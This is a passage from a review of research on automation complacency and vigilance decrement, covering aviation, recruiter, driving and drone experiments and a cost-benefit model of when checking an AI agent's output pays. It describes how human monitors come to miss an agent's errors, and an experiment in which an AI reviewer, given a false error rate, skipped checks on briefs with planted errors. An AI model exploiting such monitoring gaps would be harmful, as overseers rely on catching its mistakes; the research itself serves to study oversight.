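There was much weaker evidence for the other loop, in which success leads to less checking. Students who had seen no failures trusted the aid more and more, but the amount they checked did not measurably fall over the two hours. Five of the students who had seen twenty correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one, compared with six of those who had seen only five correct diagnoses, so a longer good record did no visible harm. These students had spent hours learning to diagnose the faults themselves and had just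 heard a warning to check everything, either of which could have weakened the effect. Still, trust can evidently rise for some time without much change in behaviour.

Expectations can affect checking even when nobody has seen a failure. Bowden and colleagues told volunteers how reliable the automation would be, and for some the expected level changed during the task. The automation missed only one conflict between aircraft. People were better at catching this failure when they expected low reliability. Their trust also grew with time on the task before the failure, which is the first step of the loop.

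### Very reliable systems

An automated routine that misses one malfunction in eight would not stay in use for long in a real cockpit. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested people at more realistic levels of reliability. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several cockpit displays for failures. One question was whether they could catch a failure that occurred only once in three sessions.

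Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and their monitoring kept getting worse with experience. They also did worse when a display took more thought to monitor. Bailey (2004) reported closely matching studies in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation that Scerbo supervised, and ranked complexity among the most important influences. Performance on the more demanding displays kept falling as people gained experience.

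The result for complexity seems to conflict with the vigilance experiments, in which performance declined less consistently on tasks that needed thought than on tasks that needed close looking. The reason may be that Gyles and colleagues' volunteers, who guarded an imaginary computer network, had no second task. A display that needs more thought takes more effort to check, so someone who is also flying an aircraft gains more by leaving it alone. Complexity would then be a bigger problem for operators who have other work to do.

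It is harder to say how much of the effect came from trust, because a more reliable system fails less often, and people miss a larger share of rare targets even without an agent to trust. Bailey also found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and who used it more often, were worse monitors overall. This fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but missing a system's failures could also lead people to trust it more.

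Similar results appear when the system raises a false alarm. *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* compared people's responses to alerts on simulated heart tracings when the system made many errors, few errors or only one. Nobody in the single-error condition rejected the incorrect alert. Accepting it was an error of commission, and participants could have judged the alert from the tracing in front of them.

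A second aid does not always solve the problem, because operators can come to rely on that as well. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure (2025)* examined simulated air traffic control in which people had one system that did much of the job and a simpler one that did less. Having both could help when only the more automated one failed, but could be harmful when both did.

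### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single explanation for complacency and automation bias, in which three kinds of influence affect how inclined an operator is to withdraw attention from an automated task. The first is the system, including how reliable and consistent it is and how much of the work it does. The second is the situation, especially the number of other tasks. The third is the operator's experience, fatigue and attitudes to technology.

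An operator who gives the task less attention may skip some of the information needed to check it, or look at that information without taking it in. As long as the agent is right, this has no bad consequences, and the saved effort makes the operator more likely to do it again. The likely result is an error of omission if the agent fails silently, or an error of commission if it gives wrong advice. Since attention falls before anything goes wrong, this account does not define complacency by the errors that follow.

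Reichenbach and colleagues recorded what their students clicked on and asked them afterwards what they had seen. Of the eleven who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seemed to have paid little attention to what the readings said. At most one person, then, knew about the contrary evidence and followed the aid anyway. Psychologists had often attributed automation bias to this kind of decision-making shortcut, in which people see the evidence against a piece of advice and give it too little weight. This is a small sample, but earlier experiments with the same kind of task had also found that up to half of those who followed wrong advice had looked at everything required to reject it.

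Parasuraman and Manzey also claimed that complacency appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention. Their main evidence was the 1993 comparison, in which people monitored the gauges well when they had no other task. The gauges were in a corner of the screen, so people with other tasks may have monitored poorly only because they were looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1997 by moving the gauges to the center. The six volunteers whose automation had constant reliability still monitored poorly, and the six whose automation had variable reliability still did well, which suggests that eye position does not fully explain the poor monitoring.

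Their second claim was that experts can also be complacent or biased. In a study published in 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they had no aid. In an experiment that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots in a simulator received a false warning of an engine fire, which their other instruments did not support. They shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that such a warning would not be enough by itself to justify doing so. Both studies support the claim about experts, but they don't show that experts are as prone to this as novices, since neither gave experts and novices the same test.

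The model predicts less benefit from practice than one might expect. The constant group in the flight simulation had well over an hour and a half to learn that the routine was missing things, but they did not improve until it stopped working altogether. Bailey and Scerbo's volunteers got worse with practice. However, they were mostly practising with a system that seemed to work well. Practice in which the agent visibly fails can have a different effect, as it did for the engineering students.

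The model's weakness is that it includes enough influences to explain opposite results. The positive loop explains a fall in checking after a run of successes, and training or instructions can explain why checking stayed level among the students. The model provides no estimate of how many correct outputs it takes before an operator starts to skim, or of how much a second task adds to the effect. It is more useful for choosing what to measure than for predicting what will happen in a particular control room.

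### Recruiters with AI advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI advice could lead people to make worse decisions. In his economic model, a person can follow the AI's advice without effort or spend a fixed amount of effort to find out the right answer.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 point and the effort of checking the AI's answer subtracts 0.1. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, following it is worth 0.8 on average and checking is worth 0.9, so the person checks and is always right. If the AI is wrong only 8% of the time, following it is worth 0.92, so the person stops checking and is wrong 8% of the time. The person chooses sensibly in both cases, but their decisions are less accurate with the better AI.

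To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide whether to interview each candidate based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The rest had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and he told them how accurate theirs was. The recruiters received feedback on the first twelve applications and none on the remaining 32, where accuracy earned a bonus of up to $20.

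The table gives his estimates for those 32 applications, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| AI right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| AI almost always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

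The strongest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about eleven seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. They did not clearly open more sections, so they seem to have spent most of the extra time thinking about what they had already seen. But recruiters with the 85% AI were not much quicker than those with no AI, so saying that the worse AI made people more attentive is at least as accurate as saying that the better one made them less attentive.

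The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua found a clearer difference on a ten-point scale that combined whether recruiters were right with how confident they were, but it was still on the edge of statistical significance. Recruiters who were right but not confident scored lower on this scale, so some of the difference may have been in confidence rather than accuracy.

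Both groups of recruiters also made more errors by rejecting correct recommendations than by accepting wrong ones, which suggests that blind trust was not their main problem. Out of every hundred recommendations from the 85% AI, about 15 were wrong, but the recruiters rejected 26. To make about 74 correct decisions, they must have accepted roughly seven wrong recommendations and rejected roughly 18 correct ones. Recruiters with the 75% AI rejected 47 out of every hundred, of which at least 22 must have been correct.

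Recruiters who reported considerable experience were especially likely to rely on their own judgment over the AI's. They gained more from the 75% AI than less experienced recruiters did, and less from the other two AIs. With the almost perfect AI, their accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for the less experienced. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that experts can be complacent, but it shows that experts can also rely too little on an accurate AI.

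Accuracy was about the same in the first and second halves of the 32 applications, but the extra time recruiters spent when they had the 75% AI fell from about twelve seconds to eight, which may mean they were becoming less careful or just faster. At these speeds, most of them finished the task in well under half an hour, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform over a long afternoon.

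Recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those with no AI, though not by enough to be sure of a difference. The best-known retelling, in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, overstates the finding by saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the passage and objects that the real failure was letting the recruiters interfere. If they had accepted every recommendation from the better AI, they would have been right 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua's model cannot capture this because it assumes that a person who makes the effort always gets the right answer, whereas recruiters without AI in the experiment were wrong on more than a quarter of the applications.

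Collins also noticed that the recruiters read different descriptions of the two AIs. The 85% AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the 75% AI as having performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that these words mattered more than the difference in accuracy between the AIs. He doubts that the result for recruiters' accuracy would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the results for time and effort. A new experiment could test the effect of the wording by giving the 85% AI the less flattering description. If recruiters then took longer over each application, the wording would be at least partly responsible for the original result for time.

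## When checking less is reasonable

In Dell'Acqua's model, it is sensible for a recruiter to stop checking a very accurate AI, even though she makes more mistakes as a result. The main objection to research on complacency also starts from the idea that a sensible choice can lead to missed errors. Nobody has time to check everything, so a missed error shows complacency only if the operator checked less than an ideal monitor would have in her place.

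### Missing a fault without being complacent

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed faults alone cannot show that an operator was complacent. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and then clears, and an operator with several other displays looks at the gauge every twenty seconds. She will miss about half the faults, even if no other schedule would serve the whole job better. Moray and Inagaki also objected that calling operators complacent puts the blame on them. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, they wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

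In 2003 Moray named three kinds of monitoring. A complacent monitor looks less often than is optimal, a sceptical one looks more often, and a "eutactic" one looks about as often as is optimal. Checking too much is also a fault, because it takes time away from other displays. SKYbrary describes the optimum as very hard to define rigorously, and without knowing it, nobody can say which kind of monitor an operator was.

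### Whether complacency explains anything

Other critics wanted to drop the concept of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that it is an everyday notion presented as a scientific one. They said that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour into measurable parts, that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. They wanted the field to study what people do and put less weight on inferred states of mind.

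Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats a circular argument that the psychologist John Flach had used as a warning: a crew lost situation awareness because they were complacent, and we know they were complacent because they lost situation awareness. Dekker accuses American investigators of reasoning this way about the crew who tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, in an accident that killed 49 people. He also describes a criminal case in which the prosecution treated an operator's "lost situation awareness" as negligence. That is a good reason to keep the word "complacency" out of courtrooms. But Dekker goes further than Moray and Inagaki's argument does when he adds that they had shown complacency to be "nonsense", because someone who measures checking against a benchmark can use the word without circular reasoning.

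Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008 by defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, bodily signals or people's own ratings, and that each is distinct from how well a person performs, so claims about them can turn out false. Trust is closely related to complacency, but complacency needs its own measure because people can trust an agent and still check it, as Reichenbach and colleagues' engineering students did.

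Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, tried to work out how often people should look at each task in the flight simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues had used in 1993. They had pilot volunteers look at one task at a time, at a pace set by a metronome, and measured how performance depended on the pace. From these results they calculated that the best schedule for all three tasks together was to look at the joystick task every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. They then compared this schedule with the recorded eye movements of 24 people who had worked in the simulation for two hours.

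People whose automation caught fourteen of sixteen malfunctions in every ten-minute block looked at the gauges too seldom. They also missed more failures than any other group, including the one whose automation caught only nine in each block. (In the 1993 experiments, the equivalent two groups had done about equally badly.) The first group checked the gauges less and less efficiently over the first three blocks, then improved, and by the eighth block checked about as well as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which should get worse the longer people work with a reliable system. The concept of complacency can therefore fail a test if there is a benchmark to test it against.

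The test was not decisive, though. The group's detection rate stayed low even after their looking had improved, so some of them were probably looking at the gauges without taking in the readings. The benchmark is also open to question. Bagheri and Jamieson scored monitoring by the percentage of failures missed, so missing two out of two counts as being as bad as missing seven out of seven. That is why their best schedule hardly changes with the automation's reliability. If each missed failure does the same damage, a person with only two to find gains much less from each look and could reasonably look less often.

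### What a check is worth

Few operators have a metronome study to consult, but a rough calculation can tell them whether a check is worth the time. It pays when

error probability × chance of catching the error × loss averted > cost of the check

Suppose that in the invented session the programmer needs 5 minutes to check a change properly, that a check catches 80% of errors, and that an error she lets through takes 200 minutes to fix. Checking a faulty change then saves 160 minutes of fixing on average. Since 5 ÷ 160 is about 3.1%, checking saves time overall if the chance of an error is higher than that. If an error took 2,000 minutes to fix, checking would save time whenever the chance of an error was above 0.31%.

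Suppose she knows that the agent gets 2% of changes wrong, and she approves fifty of them unread. She saves 250 minutes of checking. On average, one of the fifty contains an error, and checking them all would have averted 160 minutes of loss, so she has a net saving of 90 minutes. An investigator who saw only that one error might well call her complacent.

In practice she has to estimate the error probability from experience. One simple method is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After n correct outputs and no errors, the chance that the next output is wrong is then 1/(n + 2).

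| Correct outputs so far | Chance the next is wrong | Average loss a check averts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80 minutes |
| 10 | 8.3% | 13.3 minutes |
| 20 | 4.5% | 7.3 minutes |
| 30 | 3.1% | 5.0 minutes |
| 40 | 2.4% | 3.8 minutes |

After thirty correct outputs, a check takes as much effort as it is expected to save, and after that it takes more. The formula assumes that she knows the thirty were correct. If she allows for the fifth of errors that her checks miss, she needs about thirty-eight outputs that pass them to reach the same point.

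The programmer started skimming after ten changes, when a five-minute check was still worth about thirteen minutes, so on these numbers she stopped checking properly too soon. If she had read the first thirty-three changes properly and correctly found nothing wrong, her estimate would have been 1/35, or 2.9%. It would then have been reasonable to approve change thirty-four unread, even though the rounding mistake would still have gone through.

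A uniform prior is pessimistic, since it gives the first output an even chance of being wrong. If her earlier experience with the agent was worth another twenty correct outputs, she would reach the break-even point after ten, which is when she began to skim. Two observers of the same session could therefore disagree about whether she was complacent just because they started with different expectations of the agent.

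Operators who follow the rule stop checking a little too early. The rule counts only the loss that a check averts on the current output, but the operator also learns something about later outputs from each check. Someone with a lot of work ahead should therefore keep checking somewhat past the break-even point.

### How the estimate goes wrong late in a task

The estimate 1/(n + 2) assumes that the agent is as likely to err on the next output as it was on the earlier ones. But work often gets harder as it goes on, if only because people tend to hand over the easy parts first. Suppose the agent gets 1% of the first thirty changes wrong, which involve page layouts, and 15% of the last ten, which involve billing rules. Even if the programmer read the layout changes carefully, she would not learn that the agent makes more errors on billing rules. Checking a billing change takes five minutes and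 prevents an average loss of 24 minutes, so skipping all ten checks loses her a net 190 minutes on average.

Noticing a single error would help a great deal. One error in thirty-one outputs would raise her estimate to 2/33, or 6.1%, and the session would end before she saw the thirty-one more correct outputs needed to bring it back down to the break-even point. But she has stopped checking by the time the error occurs, so she doesn't notice it.

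Checking can also become less worthwhile as the work gets harder. If a check on a billing change takes ten minutes and catches only half the errors, it is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 10%. Even if the agent's error rate tripled from 3% to 9%, checking would still not be worthwhile. Bailey and Scerbo found that people monitored more demanding displays less well, and some of that neglect may have been sensible.

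The estimate also goes wrong if the programmer counts unread changes as successes. If she reads ten changes, skims twenty-three and counts all thirty-three as correct, her estimate falls to 2.9%, low enough for her to keep skimming. If all the agent's errors are silent, her estimate should have stayed at the 8.3% it reached after the tenth change, and she should still have been checking at the thirty-fourth.

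If half of the errors show up promptly without a check, each unread change with no visible problem counts as roughly half as much evidence as a checked one. Her estimate at change thirty-four would then be a little over 4%, which is still high enough to justify a check.

People make the same mistake where no automation is involved. Aerossurance describes a near miss on the railway near Doncaster in May 2015. A track team had walked back from their work without having the trains stopped, and nothing had happened, so after lunch they assumed they could do it again. One uneventful walk was very little evidence of how often trains came, and all of them later agreed that complacency had played a part.

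In a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance discusses, Gemma Innes-Jones suggested asking whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived and accepted it, rather than calling the person complacent in either case. An operator who knows that the error rate is 2% and skips the check has accepted a risk, perhaps wisely. An operator who estimates the error rate at 2.9% because she counted unread work as correct has misjudged the risk, and urging her to try harder would not correct her estimate.

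### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) develops a fuller version of this calculation, in which the operator chooses how long to check and each further minute is less likely to turn up an error than the one before. In the paper's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and a missed error results in 600 lost minutes. Checking then saves time only if more than 0.85% (5 ÷ (600 − 10)) of drafts contain an error. The best checking time is about 18 minutes a draft when 30% are faulty and about 12 minutes when 10% are.

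In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. As the agent improves, the operator reduces her checking by just enough to cancel the gain in quality, so the work gets faster but not more accurate. The finished work improves only when the agent becomes good enough to leave unchecked. The exact cancellation depends on Lijo's assumptions. If the operator stops checking as soon as she finds one error, 0.60% of drafts go out with an error with the worse agent and 0.77% with the better one, so improving the agent makes the finished work slightly worse.

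His model also estimates the loss from misplaced trust. If the real error rate is high enough to justify at least some checking, an operator who believes it is a tenth of its true value spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes a draft overall once the extra errors are counted. If she overestimates the rate tenfold, she loses only about 7 minutes. An operator who suspects that the work is getting harder should therefore lean towards the higher estimate.

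Lijo asks for much more evidence than the simple rule does before an operator stops checking. He wants enough clean audits to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the break-even point. That takes roughly three divided by the break-even rate, or 352 audits in his example. The programmer, whose break-even rate is 3.1%, would need about 95 instead of thirty. After thirty correct outputs, her best guess of the error rate equals the break-even rate, but the true rate still has a 37% chance of being higher. Thirty may be enough to justify skipping the next check, but it is weak evidence for never checking again.

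There is some evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake. Lijo cites a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people did this. He also reexamines a study of management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, taking 37.7 minutes on average. Of those given GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, 60.0% got it right, and the average time was 26.2 minutes. They may have trusted the model too much. They may also have judged correctly that careful checking was not worth the effort, since a wrong answer in an experiment harms no client. Lijo says that the published data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

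He tested his predictions on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. The model reviewed short financial briefs that another AI had apparently drafted, each with nine figures taken from three companies' official filings. Some briefs contained one deliberately planted error. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. In its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 600 minutes, so a full check counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

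When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At an error rate of 2% it usually checked nothing, at 5% it checked everything about half the time, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. His model predicts a gradual increase. A partial check would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors, but the reviewer seems to have done little more than weigh a full check against no check.

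In the next test, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups on 29 of the briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors. When it knew the true rate, it caught all 12. The false figure saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and let through errors worth 135 minutes.

The reviewer was not complacent in Moray's sense. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check loses 18 minutes on average and a full check takes 27, so checking nothing was the better of the two given the information it had. A warning that the stated record was unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the figure was unverified but checked nothing, and seven of the twelve errors got through.

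The reviewer missed sixteen errors in these tests, all in briefs where it had not looked up a line that would have exposed the mistake. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. People are less consistent. The engineering students opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The reviewer also got its error rate from a sentence in its instructions and began each brief afresh, so it had neither a run of correct work to learn from nor hours of watching beforehand. The experiment therefore tests how a false estimate of the error rate affects checking, but not how an operator comes to hold that estimate.

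Lijo's drafting model turned out not to need a reviewer for this job. It made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. That is about twice the 67 clean audits needed for 95% confidence that its error rate was below 4.5%, although many of the briefs drew on the same filings. With no information about the drafter, the reviewer checked every line of twenty briefs and found nothing to correct.

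## Experiments in which automation fails late

When a person misses an agent's error late in a session, they have usually both spent a while watching and seen the agent succeed repeatedly, so either could explain the miss. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman reported the closest classic test of this situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996).

### One failure, early or late

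Molloy and Parasuraman gave each volunteer one of three kinds of work. Some did several flight tasks at once, with the gauges automated and the other tasks done by hand. Others only monitored the automated gauges. A third group did a simple watching task, much closer to Mackworth's clock. Each volunteer encountered one failure in a half-hour session, near either the beginning or the end.

People with several tasks and people on the simple watching task were less likely to catch the failure when it came late. Those who had only the gauges to monitor did about as well at either time. Half an hour of watching faultless automation was therefore not enough to make people miss a failure on the gauges unless they also had other tasks to do. This agrees with what Parasuraman and colleagues had found in 1993.

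The decline on the simple task looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement. The decline among people with several tasks is harder to interpret, because those who encountered a late failure had both worked longer and seen the automation succeed for longer.

Giving each volunteer only one failure is realistic but makes the results imprecise, because each person provides just one catch or miss. Suppose ten of twelve people catch an early failure and six of another twelve catch a late one. Even if timing made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one experiment in five. A precise estimate requires either many volunteers or more failures per volunteer, but more failures make the agent look less trustworthy.

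### Hazards that an automated car cannot detect

Research on automated driving has mostly used more failures. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people to watch for road hazards while a simulated car drove itself for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, the share of hazards participants detected fell steeply and they responded more slowly. Participants also found the work demanding and stressful. Greenlee later told KTTZ, a public radio station in Texas, that people in such studies start by detecting 80 or 90 percent of the hazards, and that the drop over time has ranged from 10 to 40 percent depending on how hard the task is.

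The same researchers then tested 60 licensed drivers, mostly students, as described in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). The simulated car travelled at 60 mph along a straight road in fog, passing cars stopped at intersections. Most were stopped safely, but about one in nineteen stuck out just over a foot into the lane. The automation could not detect these, so the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel. Each stopped car was visible for only a third of a second. A new car appeared every two seconds for half the drivers and every four seconds for the rest.

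Even in the first ten minutes, drivers detected at best about 88% of the dangerous cars. Over the whole drive, their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent, depending on how demanding the task was. The only clear drop came between the first ten minutes and the next ten, roughly when Mackworth's successors had found a decline with much simpler displays.

Drivers also made fewer false alarms over time, so some of the drop came from a stricter response criterion. In the practice drive, one stopped car in ten was dangerous, about twice the rate in the test, so drivers may have become stricter partly because they were learning that hazards were now rarer. Sensitivity also fell slightly, but lapses of attention could explain that even if drivers saw the cars they looked at just as well as before.

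Complacency, which one of the researchers suggested as a possible cause of the decline, had little chance to develop in this experiment. In the faster version, a dangerous car appeared about every 38 seconds, and the drivers knew that the automation would miss every one. They had also handed over their phones and watches and had nothing to do except look at the road. The results are good evidence that people get worse at monitoring an automated car even when they have strong reasons to keep looking, but much weaker evidence about how well they monitor a car that has driven perfectly for a month.

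Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, compared the two kinds of driving and found that time on the road alone does not explain the decline. In another simulator study, *Mind the road* (2025), responses slowed slightly over time under automation but stayed stable when people drove by hand.

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues found the same pattern on real roads. Participants drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, sometimes by hand and sometimes while they supervised the car as it controlled its own steering and speed. They did a detection task while driving, and the researchers compared their response times over eight successive periods. Performance on the task worsened more over time when the car controlled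 steering and speed than when participants drove by hand.

The drivers may have responded more slowly because automation left them with too little to do, rather than because they had come to trust the cars. The detection task measured their general alertness and did not require them to catch the car's mistakes. Trust in a car's steering gives a driver no obvious reason to respond more slowly to an unrelated signal. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017), which measured drivers' brain responses, supports a distinction of this kind. It found one loss of attention that could begin early in an automated drive, because the driver had so little to do, and another that came after prolonged driving whether or not the car was automated.

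In *Underload on the Road*, a review of twenty papers on partially automated driving, McWilliams and Ward (2021) also blame low demand. They conclude that monotonous supervision leaves drivers under-stimulated and slower to respond in an emergency. Only two of the papers used real roads, one with drives of an hour and the other with drives of about 13 minutes. Nine papers tested each driver's response to a single critical event, as Molloy and Parasuraman had done. McWilliams and Ward excluded studies in which drivers did other tasks or could choose to. That makes the effect of low demand easier to see, but complacency should be strongest when drivers have other tasks.

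Their account seems to conflict with the high workload that Greenlee and his colleagues' drivers reported. In several of the studies that McWilliams and Ward reviewed, drivers rated their workload as lower after automated driving than after manual driving. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since deciding 15 or 30 times a minute whether a car in the fog is a foot too far forward is much harder work than sitting in a car on an empty motorway. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) had already warned that published experiments on driving vigilance had little in common with the tasks used to establish the vigilance decrement.

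### Supervising four drones

In an experiment with 131 undergraduates at the University of Central Florida, students relied less on an automated aid as the session went on, but only on the harder of two tasks. Tired operators might be expected to rely on an aid more, to save effort. Each student spent two hours supervising four simulated drones, which sent back images for analysis. The aid recommended an answer for each image, and the student accepted or changed it. The aid was right 87% of the time for roughly half the students and 60% of the time for the others.

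On the easier task, students counted the diamonds among other green shapes. On the harder one, they had 20 seconds before a photograph disappeared to decide whether the aid had correctly marked the enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from the friendly ones.

In a two-hour drone study by Wohleber and colleagues, students followed an automated aid's recommendations about tanks less and less over time, especially when the aid was right only 60% of the time. They tended to accept too many recommendations at the start and too few by the end. The researchers suggested that evaluating a recommendation is itself a task, which tired people may stop doing even when accepting good advice would save them effort.

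Alternatively, the students may have guessed more. The tank decision had only two answers, so a student who clicked at random would agree with the aid half the time, however good it was. More guessing would reduce both agreement and accuracy. With the less reliable aid, accuracy on the tanks stayed steady for about 45 minutes, fell during the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see the drones nearing the ends of their routes. But agreement and accuracy did not rise and fall together closely enough for one to explain the other. Students also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes, so part of the change was neglect of the work as a whole.

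The experiment is weaker evidence about missed errors than it might seem. Students with the better aid were more accurate overall, but someone who accepted all of its recommendations would have been right 87% of the time without catching any mistakes. Both aids also erred often enough that no student saw a long run without errors. The experiment does show that people can spend more time on a task without relying more on the agent.

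### The first failure after a clean record

People tend to be worst at catching an agent's first failure, a pattern researchers call the first-failure effect. Before that failure, they may not believe the agent can fail that way, and they have had no practice recognising the signs. Afterwards they know what to look for.

Experiments with many failures per person can hide how often people miss the first one. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that people who repeatedly meet the same few failures may become highly practised at responding to them. Suppose people catch 50% of first failures and 90% of later ones. In an experiment with fifteen failures per person, the average detection rate is about 87%, even though half the participants missed the first failure. An operator whose agent fails once a month is in much the same position as a participant facing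 the first failure.

Practice can also hide a decline in attention over time if people get better at spotting failures with each one they meet. The drivers in the foggy simulation met either 32 or 64 dangerous cars and still got worse, so practice does not always make up for the decline.

When each person sees only one failure, it is easy to confuse the effect of its coming late with the effect of its being the first. The rounding mistake in the invented session was both late and the first serious error the programmer had met. A mistake at change four would also have been her first. If she would have caught that one but missed the later one, the cause could be the extra hours, the thirty further changes that had seemed fine, or both.

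Among Reichenbach and colleagues' engineering students, seeing the aid fail early seems to have mattered more than how long it then worked well, although the numbers were small. A warning can have some of the same effect, as it did in Bowden and colleagues' air traffic experiment.

It is less clear how long the benefit of a noticed failure lasts. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), a study of automated driving, starts from the expectation that drivers monitor more closely as soon as the automation fails, then gradually relax as it works properly again. If so, a programmer who noticed an error at change thirty would be more likely to catch one at change thirty-four than a programmer who last noticed an error at change two. Research has not settled whether early or late failures reduce trust more. One earlier experiment found that late failures did, but it measured trust with a questionnaire after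 the session, when a late failure would have been fresher in people's minds. Another found that early failures reduced trust more.

### Comparing the two explanations

The vigilance decrement and complacency both predict that people will miss late errors, but they differ about what should happen when the conditions change.

| Condition | If time on watch causes the misses | If trust in the agent causes the misses | What experiments found |
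|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work with no agent | Detection still falls if the work is mostly watching | No fall, since there is no agent to trust | Detection fell on Mackworth's clock; drivers declined less by hand than with automation |
| Monitoring the agent is the only task | Detection falls | Little or no fall, since no other task competes for attention | People kept monitoring the gauges well, but drivers in the foggy simulation got worse |
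| The agent's reliability varies | No difference from steady reliability | People miss fewer failures than with steady reliability | People with variable automation caught far more failures |
| The failure comes early | People usually catch it | People usually catch it, unless they trusted the agent from the start, and then check more closely | Fewer people with several tasks missed an early failure; students who had seen one checked more |

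The result for variable reliability is the hardest to explain by time alone, because both groups in the 1993 experiment had worked for equally long. Trust doesn't easily explain the results of the foggy drives either, since the drivers knew exactly what the automation would miss. Time and trust can evidently each have an effect largely without the other.

The single-task results are compatible if some displays are more tiring than others. A gauge pointer stayed out of place for ten seconds, while a dangerous car disappeared after a third of a second, so a brief lapse mattered far more in the driving task. Code review is closer to the gauge task in this respect, because the reviewer can look at each line for as long as she likes. If she also has email to answer and another project to work on, trusting the agent too much is probably a larger danger than fatigue.

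Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether reliable automation makes people's minds wander more. Sixteen people at a French aerospace laboratory supervised an autopilot as it steered a drone around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. In one session the autopilot chose the wrong route around 27 of the 67 groups of obstacles. In the other it made only five mistakes, and the first came after 23 correct choices. Every few minutes, the participants answered a questionnaire about what they had been thinking about.

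Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. People trusted the more reliable autopilot more, but their minds did not clearly wander more when they supervised it. This suggests that time on watch, rather than trust, caused the wandering, though with sixteen people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability. Participants also had to click a button twice for each group of obstacles, and an orange circle appeared when the drone came too close to one. They therefore had less opportunity to stop checking than someone looking for defects that trigger no warning. Measuring mind wandering can also miss complacency, because an operator who trusts the agent may turn to other work and concentrate fully on that.

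When vigilance decrement and over-reliance are both present, it may be impossible to say what share of the misses each caused. Suppose a fresh operator reads every output and notices 90% of the errors. After several hours, she would notice only 75% of the errors in what she reads. If trust also leads her to read only half the outputs, she catches half of 75%, or 37.5%.

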